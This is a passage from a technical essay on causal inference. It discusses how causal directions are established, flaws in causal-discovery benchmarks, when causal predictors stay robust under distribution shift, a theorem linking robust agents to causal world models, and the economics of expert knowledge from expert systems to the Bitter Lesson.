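The rows differ only in the two middle columns, which hold outcomes nobody can observe, so the data an analyst uses to estimate the effect can't test the assumption. A new study that assigned the drug by coin toss could expose the error, but it would also make the assumption about the old data unnecessary.

### Where directions come from

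The causal direction is often common knowledge. One of the pairs Mooij and colleagues use is the altitude of weather stations and their average temperature, where altitude clearly affects temperature and not the reverse. Experts were much less sure about HDL and heart disease. Even when an algorithm chooses the arrows, people have usually chosen the variables, and Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) observe in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that this choice already contains a significant amount of prior knowledge. Researchers have also begun to ask language models for causal directions, hoping to save experts' time.

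Time order is another source of information about causal direction. Granger causality, a common method for data recorded over time, tests whether the past of one variable helps predict another. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (Wang and Kording, 2022) describes it as relying on the assumption that causes come before effects. But a common cause can produce the same order. A barometer falls before a storm but doesn't cause it. The time of measurement can also mislead. The Framingham researchers measured HDL years before patients were diagnosed with heart disease, but the disease may already have been developing in their arteries.

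An experiment gives the most direct answer, and ten trials would probably be enough to distinguish models A and B. If someone sets X to 2 in ten cases, the expected average of Y is 1.6 under A and 0 under B, with standard errors of about 0.2 and 0.3. Ten such trials are more informative here than any number of passive observations. The experimenter still has to assume that the intervention changed only X, and most HDL drugs changed more than HDL.

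### Assumptions about noise

The last source works by restricting how noise enters the model, so that only one causal direction fits. It would suit Loftus's economic argument best, because the same software could process any pair of variables without an expert.

LiNGAM, short for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, assumes straight-line effects and noise that is not normally distributed. Suppose that X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the noise is also 1 or −1 and independent of X, and Y = X + noise. The best line for predicting Y from X is Y = X, and its error is 1 or −1 whatever X is. The best line for predicting X from Y is X = Y/2, which is right when Y is 2 or −2 and wrong by 1 when Y is 0. The size of this error depends on Y. That could not happen if Y caused X through a straight line with independent noise, so under LiNGAM's assumptions X must be the cause.

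When the noise is normal, the errors are independent in both directions, so LiNGAM can't tell model A from model B. Kugler and colleagues found that DirectLiNGAM, a popular version, performs worse as the noise approaches a normal distribution.

Additive noise models assume that Y = f(X) + noise, where f can be a curve and the noise is independent of X. In the office example, discomfort was the square of the temperature's distance from 22 °C. With some noise added, discomfort varies by the same amount around that curve at every temperature. But the temperature is near 22 °C when discomfort is low and can be well above or below it when discomfort is high, so no single curve with constant noise describes temperature as a function of discomfort.

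An algorithm can apply this idea by fitting a curve in each direction, measuring how strongly the errors depend on the input, and choosing the direction with less dependence. Mooij and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a version of this procedure finds the direction in which an additive noise model fits, provided it fits in only one. They treat it as an empirical assumption that this is also the causal direction, since Y might cause X in an unusual way that happens to look like additive noise from X to Y.

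A method can be wrong almost every time when noise enters the data differently from how the method assumes. *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (2026) compares several methods on simulated sets of 100 pairs. They include RESIT, which assumes additive noise, and a version of information geometric causal inference (IGCI), which in effect picks the variable whose distribution is closer to normal as the cause.

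| How the simulated data arise | RESIT | IGCI |
|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | 100% | 100% |
| The cause also changes the spread of the noise | 3% | 99% |
| Noise multiplies the effect | 5% | 100% |
| Random functions of the cause and noise | 78% | 38% |

*Share of pairs with the correct direction.*

A coin toss would score 50%, so RESIT's 3% means it consistently gave the wrong answer. Users need to know how noise enters the system to tell which row applies, and that knowledge is a kind of domain input.

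### Tests on real pairs

Mooij and colleagues tested such methods on 95 of 100 pairs of variables from 37 datasets in fields such as meteorology, biology and economics, leaving out the five pairs in which at least one variable was not a single number. The methods had to choose a direction for every pair. Some pairs came from the same dataset, such as the four that matched the age of abalone, a shellfish, with different measures of weight, so the researchers weighted the pairs to make each dataset count equally.

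The original additive noise method was right 63% of the time and a variant 69%, each give or take 10 percentage points. Both scores are better than chance, but the team compared 37 methods, and one of them could easily have done well by luck. The team estimated that a score of 65% would be significant only with about 120 independent pairs, roughly four times as many as it effectively had. Two versions of IGCI were also fragile. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one billionth reduced their accuracy to chance, possibly because they had relied on how the recorded values were rounded.

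Later scores are somewhat higher but hard to compare. In *One Ruler*, Stienstra (2026) reran several methods on about 100 of the pairs, without tuning them and requiring an answer for every pair. Accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 77.2%. The best method, SLOPE, had a published score of 82.4%, but that excluded pairs for which it gave no answer. A simple compression method scored 74.7%. It sorts one variable by the other and measures how small an ordinary file-compression program can make the result. *FoundCause* (2026) compared twelve methods on 102 pairs. The highest weighted score was 69.8%, a new pretrained network scored 68.4% and DirectLiNGAM scored 49.8%.

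The pairs also have weaknesses as a test. *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)* (2026) points out that nobody established the "true" directions by intervention, so these automatic methods are scored against expert judgment. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) reports that the causes in the collection are more often discrete than the effects, and a method might exploit this difference without detecting causation. The collection also includes only pairs presumed to have a correct direction. When Stienstra simulated pairs that were related only through a hidden common cause, SLOPE still chose directions, and its confidence was no lower than for real causal pairs.

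### Simulated benchmarks that leak the answer

The true causal graph is known for simulated data, but *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) found that variances in the usual simulations reveal the causal order. Each simulated variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus its own noise, so variance tends to increase from cause to effect. In a chain with weights of 1.5 and noise of variance 1, the first variable has a variance of 1, the second 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25, and the third 1.5² × 3.25 + 1 ≈ 8.3, so sorting the variables by variance recovers their causal order.

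Reisach and colleagues defined *varsortability* as the share of causal paths that run from lower to higher variance. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, where 0.5 would mean that variance gives no information about causal direction. They wrote a deliberately crude algorithm that sorts variables by variance and regresses each on the ones before it. This algorithm matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent algorithms that had seemed remarkably good at recovering causal graphs. When they rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, NOTEARS and GOLEM no longer recovered the right graph or even its equivalence class.

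Real data offer no such dependable clue, because changing the unit from meters to millimeters multiplies a variance by a million. In a well-known set of protein measurements, varsortability was 0.57.

Some clues to causal order survive rescaling. In the same chain, the share of each variable's variance that comes from its cause rises from 0 to 69% and then 88%, whatever the units. In *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023) found that a related measure, how well all the other variables together explain each one, also tends to rise along the causal order. An algorithm that sorts by this measure can match or beat established ones on simulated data. How common the pattern is in real data is still an open question.

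*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) offers a simulation method designed to avoid both patterns, but *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) reports that the method produces the second pattern in reverse in dense graphs. Kugler and colleagues suspect that no benchmark can avoid the problem, because any restriction on the simulated models favors some algorithms over others.

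One of their own experiments supports this. It compared DirectLiNGAM with FLOP, an algorithm that finds only the equivalence class, from which the researchers then picked a graph at random. FLOP did better on random graphs, even though the data met all of DirectLiNGAM's assumptions, because the classes were so small that picking at random added little error. On chains of 50 variables, DirectLiNGAM did better.

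Benchmark data can still reveal causal order through the variables' variances. *Composable Causality* (2026) measured a varsortability of 0.93 among simultaneous variables in a time-series benchmark. Rescaling the data reduced the leading method's margin over its best rival from 0.23 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. High scores in simulations are therefore weak evidence that an algorithm can replace an expert.

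### Moving or weakening the assumptions

Researchers who want causal answers from observational data can replace or weaken their assumptions but cannot eliminate them, because an unrestricted model in either causal direction can fit any dataset, as the percentile argument shows.

Wang and Kording used a simulation of the MOS 6502, an old microprocessor, to test whether a neural network could learn to identify causes from examples. They disturbed each distinct transistor in turn to see which others changed. They then trained the network on passive recordings from half of the transistors, with the results of these experiments as labels, and tested it on the other half. It identified causes better than Granger causality and other standard methods. This approach replaces a written theory of what causal pairs look like with experiments and the assumption that the remaining transistors behave like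 those in the training set. Pretrained causal discovery models similarly rely on simulated examples.

Weakening an assumption usually means accepting a less precise answer, such as a class of equivalent graphs or a range of possible effects. In the drug example, assuming ignorability gave an effect of 20 points. With no assumption about the unseen outcomes, the recovery rate could be from 30% to 80% if everyone took the drug and from 20% to 70% if nobody did, so the average effect could be anywhere from −40 to +60 points. If a pharmacologist can vouch that the drug never prevents a recovery, the range narrows to between 0 and +60 points. That range still includes zero, so it doesn't show that the drug works.

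## Theory: when a causal predictor wins under changed conditions

A causal model can also guide ordinary prediction, where the only aim is low error and nobody plans to intervene, by determining which variables a predictor may use. Advocates recommend a *causal predictor*, which uses only variables judged to be causes of the target, over an *all-features predictor*, which uses all recorded variables. They accept that this discards useful information because they expect the causal predictor to stay accurate when the data shift.

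### The invariance argument

Suppose X is a worker's exposure to a toxic dust, Y is the severity of the lung disease it causes, and Z is a symptom score, each measured relative to its average. Dust damages lungs the same way everywhere, so the relation between X and Y should be the same in a new hospital. The relation between Y and Z is less dependable, because another hospital may record symptoms less carefully. Z is an *anti-causal feature*, meaning an effect of the target, Y. According to *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023), the economist Trygve Haavelmo first formalized the idea that a model that predicts a target from its direct causes keeps working when someone intervenes on other variables.

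Let Y = X + noise and Z = Y + noise, where X and the two noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from X alone is X. Its error is the noise in Y, so its mean squared error is 1. X and Z are each one noise term away from Y, so the best prediction from both is their average, (X + Z)/2. Its error is half the difference between the two noise terms, which gives a mean squared error of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Adding the symptom score Z therefore halves the mean squared error in training.

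If the noise in Z has variance s² at a new hospital, the all-features predictor's error becomes (1 + s²)/4, while the causal predictor's error is still 1. The causal predictor has the lower error only if s² is above 3, so the variance of the noise in the symptom score has to more than triple before leaving the score out improves predictions.

*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) turned the argument into a theorem. A set of variables is invariant if the distribution of Y given those variables is the same in every environment (a setting that supplies data). If the new environment can be any distribution that preserves the relation between an invariant set and Y, no predictor, even one with more variables, has a smaller worst-case squared error than the best predictor of Y from that set. The causes of Y form an invariant set if they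 are all recorded and the shifts come from interventions on variables other than Y, so the theorem then applies to the causal predictor.

In the dust example, the causal predictor's error is 1 whatever happens to X and Z. At a hospital where a clerk has shuffled the symptom scores, Z is unrelated to the other variables. The best possible prediction there is X, and every rival has an error of at least 1. This proves that no rival can have a lower worst-case error than the causal predictor.

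That hospital may not exist, but a causal predictor can also win on average. Suppose that Z = γY + noise, where γ was 1 in training but varies among new hospitals with mean 1 and variance v. The all-features predictor's average error is then (1 + v)/2, so it loses to the causal predictor once v exceeds 1. That is a lot of variation, since if γ were normally distributed with v = 1, symptom scores would fall as the disease got worse in about one hospital in six. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a more general result for predictors trained on several environments. If γ averages zero, the invariant predictor is never worse on average than one that pools the data and uses every feature. For any other mean, it wins once γ varies enough.

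### Conditions that can fail

The causal predictor loses its protection if the mechanism that produces Y changes. Suppose a new kind of dust raises severity by c at every level of exposure, so that Y = X + c + noise. The causal predictor's error is then 1 + c² and the all-features predictor's is 0.5 + c²/4, so using all features is better for every c. Symptoms get worse along with the disease, so a predictor that includes them corrects for half of the shift.

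Data from the old hospitals can't rule out such a change. An analyst can test whether a set of variables is invariant across the training environments, but not whether it will stay invariant in a new one, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress. They believe nobody can prove anything useful about unseen environments without assuming some invariance of this kind.

The causal predictor's error may change even when the mechanism stays the same. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) show in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* that the error is constant if Y is a function of its causes plus independent noise. But if severity varies more among heavily exposed workers, the error grows when exposure rises, even though the prediction formula is still the best one available from X.

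A learner may also not know the formula over the range where it must predict, which is why the ten averages failed in the overheated office even when the square law held. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) shows that when interventions push the inputs outside the training range, a learner needs strong assumptions about the shape of the relation, such as that it continues in a straight line.

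### Shifts with a limit

The theorem allows the other variables to change without limit, but a hospital may know roughly how bad its symptom records can get. The predictor (1 − w)X + wZ gives the symptom score a weight of w and has an error of (1 − w)² + w²s². If s² never exceeds 4, a weight of 1/5 minimizes the worst-case error. The error is then at most 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, which is below the causal predictor's error of 1.

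The same is true of any finite limit. If s² is at most S, the best weight on Z is 1/(1 + S) and the worst-case error is S/(1 + S), which is below 1. The best weight shrinks toward zero as S grows, so the causal predictor is the limiting case for someone who can't rule out any change in Z.

The causal predictor has an advantage over the compromise because it doesn't depend on a guess about S. If the true variance were 25, the predictor with w = 1/5 would have an error of 1.64. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) proves that such predictors, which are optimal for a particular set of interventions but not causal, can lose their guarantee when the analyst has misjudged the interventions.

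Sometimes an analyst knows which variables will shift. Kühne and colleagues give the example of an insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety features and color. Customers who see that both affect the premium can change either. Better safety features lower both the predicted and the true risk, but a different color lowers only the predicted risk. A predictor that uses only causes removes the incentive to choose a car by its color.

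But the insurer can still use any effect of the target that customers can't influence. The *stable blanket* of Y contains its causes, the effects that no intervention reaches even indirectly, and the other causes of those effects. Kühne and colleagues prove that, under any intervention, the error of the best predictor from the stable blanket is no higher than that of the best predictor from only the causes. In the dust example, suppose that a blood test works identically in every hospital and gives W = Y + noise, where the noise has variance 1. The predictor (X + W)/2 then has an error of 0.5 however noisy the symptom score becomes. Choosing this predictor takes further domain input, because someone has to know that the blood test is stable and the symptom score isn't.

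Even the stable blanket sometimes excludes too much. In a version of a counterexample from Kühne and colleagues, a disease with no recorded causes affects half of all patients. One machine detects it perfectly, another is wrong 10% of the time, and hospitals differ in which patients they send to which machine. Because the choice of machine shifts between hospitals and affects the test result, the stable blanket is empty. Its predictor gives everyone a 50% chance of disease, with a squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses both the result and the machine has an error of at most 0.09 in every hospital, because each machine's accuracy never changes.

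### The price of a wrong direction

So far the analyst has known that X is the cause. Another analyst might decide that persistent coughing damages the lungs, take Z for the cause, and leave out X. The best prediction from Z alone is 2Z/3. Its error in training is 0.67, lower than the error from predicting with X, so a check on held-out cases would seem to support the mistake.

| What changes after training | True cause: X | All features: (X + Z)/2 | Wrong cause: 2Z/3 |
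|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Variance of exposure rises to 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| Variance of symptom noise rises to 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.56 |
| Variance of symptom noise rises to 9 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.22 |
| Symptom scores become unrelated to the disease, with variance 3 | 1 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Severity rises by 2 at every level of exposure | 5 | 1.5 | 1.11 |

*Mean squared error. Each predictor was fitted before the change.*

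The predictor based on the wrong cause does worse than the all-features predictor in every row but the last. Changes in exposure also affect it, but not the other two predictors. Restricting a predictor to supposed causes therefore protects it only if the causal direction is right, and otherwise can be worse than no restriction. The causal predictor is robust in the sense that concerns changing data, but it depends on a specific assumption that may be false.

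Getting the causal direction wrong can also slow retraining. If X causes Y and the distribution of X changes, a model built from P(X) and P(Y|X) needs to update only P(X), whereas a model built from P(Y) and P(X|Y) usually has to update both parts. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) shows that after an intervention on the cause, the model with the right direction adapts faster by a large factor.

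Less obvious errors in the graph can also make predictions worse. Kühne and colleagues tested their methods on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with colored lamps and sensors whose makers provide a partial causal graph. The target was a yes-or-no variable computed from one infrared sensor. An opponent could choose among up to 49 experimental settings, which altered two other sensors, to push the average prediction down. A predictor that used only the lamp settings, which a reader of the partial graph might take to be the only safe inputs, had a higher error than one that also used two unaffected sensors. Readings from different sensors were related even when the lamp settings were the same, perhaps because of background light. A method that looked for invariance in data from three environments found the better set of inputs without a graph. The predictor that used all features was the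 only one the opponent could influence much, and it did worst when the opponent had many settings to choose from.

### Unobserved causes and their proxies

In Nastl and Hardt's benchmark study, among others, predictors restricted to causes often did no better than predictors that used all the variables. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) offers one explanation. If some causes of the target are missing from the data, a variable that isn't a cause may act as a proxy for them, and leaving it out loses information that the recorded causes can't replace.

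In their running example, in slightly different notation, Y = U + C + noise and P = U − C + noise, where U is an unrecorded cause, C is a recorded cause and P is the proxy. U, C and both noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from C alone is C, with an error of 2, because C gives no information about U or the noise in Y. Adding P gives the prediction (3C + P)/2, with an error of 1.5.

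Whether the proxy helps depends on the shift. If the noise in P has variance q in a new environment, the predictor with the proxy has an error of (5 + q)/4, and dropping the proxy is better once q exceeds 3. If the average of U rises by m instead, the error is 2 + m² without the proxy and 1.5 + m²/4 with it, so the proxy reduces the error by more as the shift grows. The mechanism behind Y hasn't changed in this second case, but it appears to have changed to an analyst who can't see U, as it did when the new dust raised everyone's severity.

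Zuo and Wang derive an exact condition for their example. Let β be the weight on P in the fitted predictor, and let m be the distance between the new average of U and its average in training. Dropping the proxy is better exactly when

variance of P − variance of C > (2 + (2 − β)m²)/β.

With β = 1/2 and m = 0, the right-hand side is 4 and the left-hand side is 1 + q, so the threshold is again q = 3. Both variances can be measured without knowing Y, so unlabeled data from the new environment may show whether the proxy is still reliable.

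Their method, environment-adaptive covariate selection, learns such a rule from many training environments. It fits one predictor for each set of variables, summarizes each environment by statistics such as variances and correlations, and learns which predictor tends to do best for a given summary. The method doesn't require knowing which variables are causes, but it can learn the rule only if the proxy was disrupted in some training environments.

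No rule of this kind can always succeed. If the variance of P rises by 8, the extra variation may come from U, which also affects Y, or from noise in the proxy.

| Source of the extra variance in P | C only | C and P |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden cause U | 10 | 3.5 |
| Noise in the proxy | 2 | 3.5 |

*Mean squared error of predictors fitted before the change.*

C and P have the same joint distribution in both rows, so more unlabeled data can't show whether to keep the proxy. The choice requires labels from the new environment or someone who knows what changed.

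Zuo and Wang also tried the method on 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., treating each day as an environment and predicting rentals from four weather variables. Its mean squared error was 33.78, compared with 35.08 for ordinary regression on all four. Invariant causal prediction keeps only variables that appear in every apparently invariant set. It found no such variables, so it always predicted the average and had an error of 47.44. A more flexible model that adjusted every coefficient to the day's weather statistics had the lowest error, 30.37. For predicting income across American states and Puerto Rico, the method had an error of 0.6140, compared with 0.6165 for ordinary regression. This difference was small relative to the variation between groups of states.

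### A few labels from the new setting

The worst-case theorem assumes that the user has no labeled cases from the new environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that a user with unlimited labeled cases from it can't do better than to train on those alone. Most users are between these extremes, like a hospital that has plenty of records from elsewhere and a few confirmed diagnoses of its own.

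*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation for linear predictors. It represents causal knowledge as a list I of |I| candidate sets of variables that might be invariant. The analyst fits one predictor per set on the plentiful old data, then uses n_Q labeled cases from the new setting to choose among them. An analyst who knows the graph and the shift may need only one or two candidates, but without any causal knowledge the list must include every subset of the variables.

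What matters is the *risk margin*, the difference in error in the new setting between a candidate and the best candidate. Kostin and colleagues prove that their procedure can exploit the list when the margins exceed about

log|I| / n_Q,

up to constant factors. The old data must be plentiful, the best candidate must be close to the best linear predictor for the new setting, and n_Q must be at least somewhat larger than the number of variables. With 16 candidates and 100 labeled cases, the threshold is 2.77/100, or about 0.028. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the labeled cases may require a margin of about the square root of that, 0.17.

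The procedure splits the new cases into two halves. It fits a fresh predictor on the first half and discards candidates whose predictions are far from the fresh predictor's. If none survive, it returns the fresh predictor, which prevents it from doing much worse than a learner that ignores the old data. Otherwise, it uses the second half to combine the surviving candidates, discards those far from the combination, and repeats until a round discards none.

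Below the threshold, the list is of little use. Kostin and colleagues prove that with two candidates and a margin smaller than about 1/n_Q, every algorithm has, in some cases, a fixed chance of losing an amount proportional to the margin, even with unlimited old data. Because labels are noisy, it takes about 1/Δ of them to tell apart two predictors whose mean squared difference is Δ. When the margin is small, the loss from a bad choice is also small. Whether longer lists need the factor log|I| is still open.

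One of their examples is a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes, genetic predisposition and sun exposure, and two symptoms. Between the old and new populations, the averages of both causes and one symptom shift by t, measured in standard deviations of the noise, while the other symptom is stable. A predictor that uses only the causes has an error of 1, and adding the stable symptom lowers it to 0.5. Using all four features gives an error of 1/3 + t²/9, which is the lowest of the three until t reaches about 1.22 and exceeds the causes-only error when t is above about 2.45.

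They then simulated the choice with four or eight labeled cases and lists of two, eight or 16 candidates. The length of the list hardly mattered for small shifts, where every version used all the features. It didn't matter for very large shifts either, because the bad candidates were so inaccurate that a few labels exposed them, even with all 16 subsets on the list. Causal knowledge helped most at medium shifts. With four labels, the procedure's error there rose above that of the best invariant predictor, and the gap generally grew with the length of the list. The gap was smaller with eight labels.

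Testing old data for invariance is not always a good way to get the list. If the old populations differ only in genetic predisposition, invariant causal prediction identifies only that variable as a cause. If sun exposure then shifts in the new population, the resulting predictor has an error of 2 + t², which is higher than the error from using every feature. In a study of gene activity, Kostin and colleagues found no set of genes that passed the invariance tests, so they had to use all 512 subsets instead.

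### Robust agents and causal models

The results so far show that causal knowledge can be enough for robust prediction. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a converse, that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An agent here is anything that makes decisions based on what it observes to maximize a payoff, including a classifier that chooses a label.

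*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the intuition as an induction. To get a good payoff no matter what is disturbed, an agent must account for how the direct causes of the payoff affect it, then how their own causes affect them, and so on back through everything that influences the payoff.

The proof shows how to extract the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent bets on whether Y will be 1 or 0 and wins if it is right. X might cause Y, and we want to know q, the probability that Y = 1 after do(X = 1). We tell the agent that we will set X to 1 with probability p and otherwise set Y to 0. Y is then 1 with probability pq, so an optimal agent bets on 1 when pq is above 0.5. If we raise p and the agent switches its bet at p = 0.625, then q = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

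A similar lottery with do(X = 0) gives the probability that Y = 1 when X is 0. If the two probabilities differ, X affects Y. If Y caused X instead, the probabilities would be equal, because setting X would not change Y. Richens and Everitt generalize this to any number of variables, including ones the agent never observes. An optimal agent's decisions reveal the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect the payoff, directly or indirectly.

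Real agents make mistakes. An agent that switched its bet at p = 0.60 would lose at most four percentage points in its chance of winning, and we would estimate the probability as 0.83 instead of 0.80. In general, when an agent's *regret* (its shortfall from the best possible payoff) is small, the error in the recovered model is proportional to it. Weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with small regret.

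The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine the payoff, as a forecast doesn't affect the weather.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise an agent could do well without learning anything about it.
- The agent must do well under all *local interventions* and all lotteries over them. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing it or adding a constant.
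- The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as one in which a variable changes only the spread of a payoff and never its average.

The agent also knows which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because adapting to an unknown shift needs at least as much knowledge.

The third condition is the most demanding. The all-features predictor in the dust example works under any change in exposure, but it came from an ordinary regression that contains no information about whether X causes Y. Robustness to a few kinds of shift may require little or no causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts would reveal a less complete model.

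Later work has relaxed the first condition. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a similar result for agents whose actions change their environment, such as a factory robot that moves and uses tools. They also apply it to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the situation. *General agents contain world models* (2025) has a related theorem about agents that can pursue many goals. The theorem excludes agents that look only one step ahead, because they can act optimally without learning how likely each state is to lead to another. This suggests that different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge.

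The theorem describes what information a robust agent's decisions contain, however the agent was trained or built, so it doesn't imply that a person has to supply the causal model. A neural network trained by trial and error across many altered environments could satisfy it without any component that an engineer would recognize as a causal graph. For Loftus's argument, this means that needing causal knowledge is separate from needing an expert.

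The theorem also doesn't imply that such training will work. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data don't determine the causal structure, no agent can learn it from them, so none can be robust to all the shifts. For example, passive records alone can't distinguish models A and B, which have opposite causal directions. The missing information has to come from experiments, varied environments, further assumptions or an expert.

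*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) illustrates the first two of these sources. Its model learns causal structure from recordings of several agents acting together in simulated coordination tasks. Errors in the learned structure fell steadily as the interventions in the recordings became stronger, and the model's errors in evaluating unfamiliar behavior fell by up to a factor of 100. Structural knowledge helped when the model had only partial observations or faced new layouts, but corrupted structural knowledge was worse than none.

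## History and economics: what expert input costs at scale

An agent that can act on its surroundings may learn causal structure without help. But many projects start from records that somebody else collected, and a person then has to supply the causal knowledge that the data don't provide. Loftus argues that paying such a person for every task makes a method hard to sell widely. Companies tried to build a business on expert input in the 1980s, with expert systems.

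### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

An expert system is a program that solves problems in a narrow field using knowledge that specialists have put into words. Typically, a "knowledge engineer" interviews the specialists and turns their answers into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped build one of the first such programs, called this step the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*, because it limited the programs more than their reasoning ability did. Researchers soon formed a community around the problem. In 1986, the organizers of a workshop on knowledge acquisition planned for about 40 participants and received some 120 papers.

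Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe the labor behind one of the most successful expert systems. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold VAX computers that typically had about 90 components, and it had to make sure every order was complete and consistent. Three attempts to automate this work had failed, at least partly because ordinary programming made the knowledge hard to inspect and change. In 1978, DEC began working with John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University on R1, a program that took a customer's order, added or replaced parts where necessary, and drew diagrams of the finished machine.

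In early 1980, the prototype had roughly 750 rules and a database of some 4,000 parts, and it kept making mistakes. Developing it into XCON, DEC's working product, took more than 50 person-years and brought the total to about 3,500 rules. Bobrow and colleagues put the number of added rules at 2,500. That is about one rule per person per week, although some of the effort went into other work.

About half of the new rules refined what the system already did, about 35% dealt with new types of computer, and about 15% extended the system to tasks like laying out cables. DEC therefore had to keep adding knowledge as its products and the system's job changed. It made a specific person responsible for each kind of error users reported, and upkeep remained expensive.

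DEC still benefited from XCON. It configured more than 97% of VAX-11 orders, faster and more accurately than before, which mattered because customers paid only once their machines worked. But its rules described DEC's own products, so another manufacturer would have had little use for them.

Finding the right expert can also be hard. When Xerox built Pride, a program that helps engineers design the paper path in a copier, the developers found that the knowledge was spread among many people. Some engineers could produce plausible designs but couldn't analyze whether they would work, while others mainly analyzed their colleagues' designs.

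Much of the knowledge in expert systems was not causal. Mycin, a medical program, linked symptoms to diseases but had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments help. Sophie, a research program that reasoned about physical devices, came closer to a causal model. It used the same knowledge to predict how a device would behave and, when the device behaved differently, to suggest which part had broken. Bobrow and colleagues considered systems of this kind too slow for large applications at the time. The bottleneck is therefore evidence about the effort needed to acquire expert knowledge in general. Causal knowledge might take less effort, because one fact about how a part works can serve several purposes, or more effort, because it is harder to check.

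### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, reinforcement learning pioneer Sutton (2019) argues that investments in expert knowledge rarely last. He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform those built on expert knowledge by a large margin. He means two methods, learning and search, where search is trying out many possibilities.

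In 1997, a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching deeply through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to build in human understanding of the game, and they dismissed the program's method as "brute force". The same pattern occurred in Go about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, and Sutton considers that effort irrelevant, or worse, once programs could search effectively at scale. The Go programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.

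In the 1970s, the American defense research agency DARPA sponsored a similar contest in speech recognition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed more computation and less of this knowledge, and the statistical methods won. Deep learning later used even more computation and even less human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers used to write programs that detected edges or particular shapes, but now they train neural networks that learn their own features.

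Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Over a typical project, a researcher's computing power looks fixed, and when it is fixed, the only way to improve a program is to add knowledge. Over a longer period, the available computing power grows. If the price of computation halves every two years while an expert's salary stays at $100,000 a year, a calculation that costs $1 million today will cost about $31,000 in ten years and about $1,000 in twenty. Ten years of the expert's time will still cost $1 million.

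Cheap computation alone wouldn't make expert knowledge harmful, since a program could use both. Sutton accepts this but thinks the two conflict in practice. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, they become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate programs in ways that make them harder to scale up. In the pattern he describes, built-in knowledge helps at first, progress then levels off, and a breakthrough eventually comes from more search or learning. He advises researchers to build in only methods for discovering structure, not human ideas about space, objects or symmetries. His essay doesn't mention causation, but he would presumably leave out an expert's causal graph too.

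### The common task framework

Loftus, following the linguist Mark Liberman and the statistician David Donoho, calls the *common task framework*, a way to compare methods, the "secret sauce" of machine learning's success. Everyone works on the same task with the same data, a single score ranks the entries, and anyone can compete. Organizers usually keep some of the data hidden until the final scoring.

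The framework also reduces the need for experts. People label the data once, and thousands of competitors can then use it without knowing much about the subject. A short program can compute the score, so no specialist has to judge the entries.

However, a score based only on prediction puts any restricted method at a disadvantage. Let F be the set of all predictors a competitor could submit and C the subset that satisfies some restriction, such as using only causes of the target. Then

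lowest error in F ≤ lowest error in C,

because anyone choosing from F can also choose the best predictor in C. Loftus makes this point about interpretable causal models. In the dust example, a competition with test data from the original hospital would rank the causal predictor, with its error of 1, behind the all-features predictor, with 0.5.

The inequality applies to the best possible predictors, which competitors may not find if they have little data. A restriction can then help, because it leaves fewer coefficients to estimate. If competitors fitted the two predictors to only four workers' records, without an intercept, both would have an expected error of 1.5. With five records, the expected error would be 1 for the all-features predictor and 1.33 for the restricted one, and most competitions supply far more data than that.

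Organizers could use the same framework to score estimates of a treatment's effect instead of predictions, but they would first have to know the true effect. Outside a simulation, that usually takes a randomized experiment, which costs much more than labeling photographs. Methods that predict well have therefore won the most competitions partly because prediction is cheaper to test.

### An illustrative cost model

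A simple model with invented figures can make the economic argument more precise. Suppose that a general system costs $1,000,000 to build and $1,000 to apply to each task. A causal analysis costs nothing to set up but takes $20,000 of expert work per task. For N tasks, the total costs are

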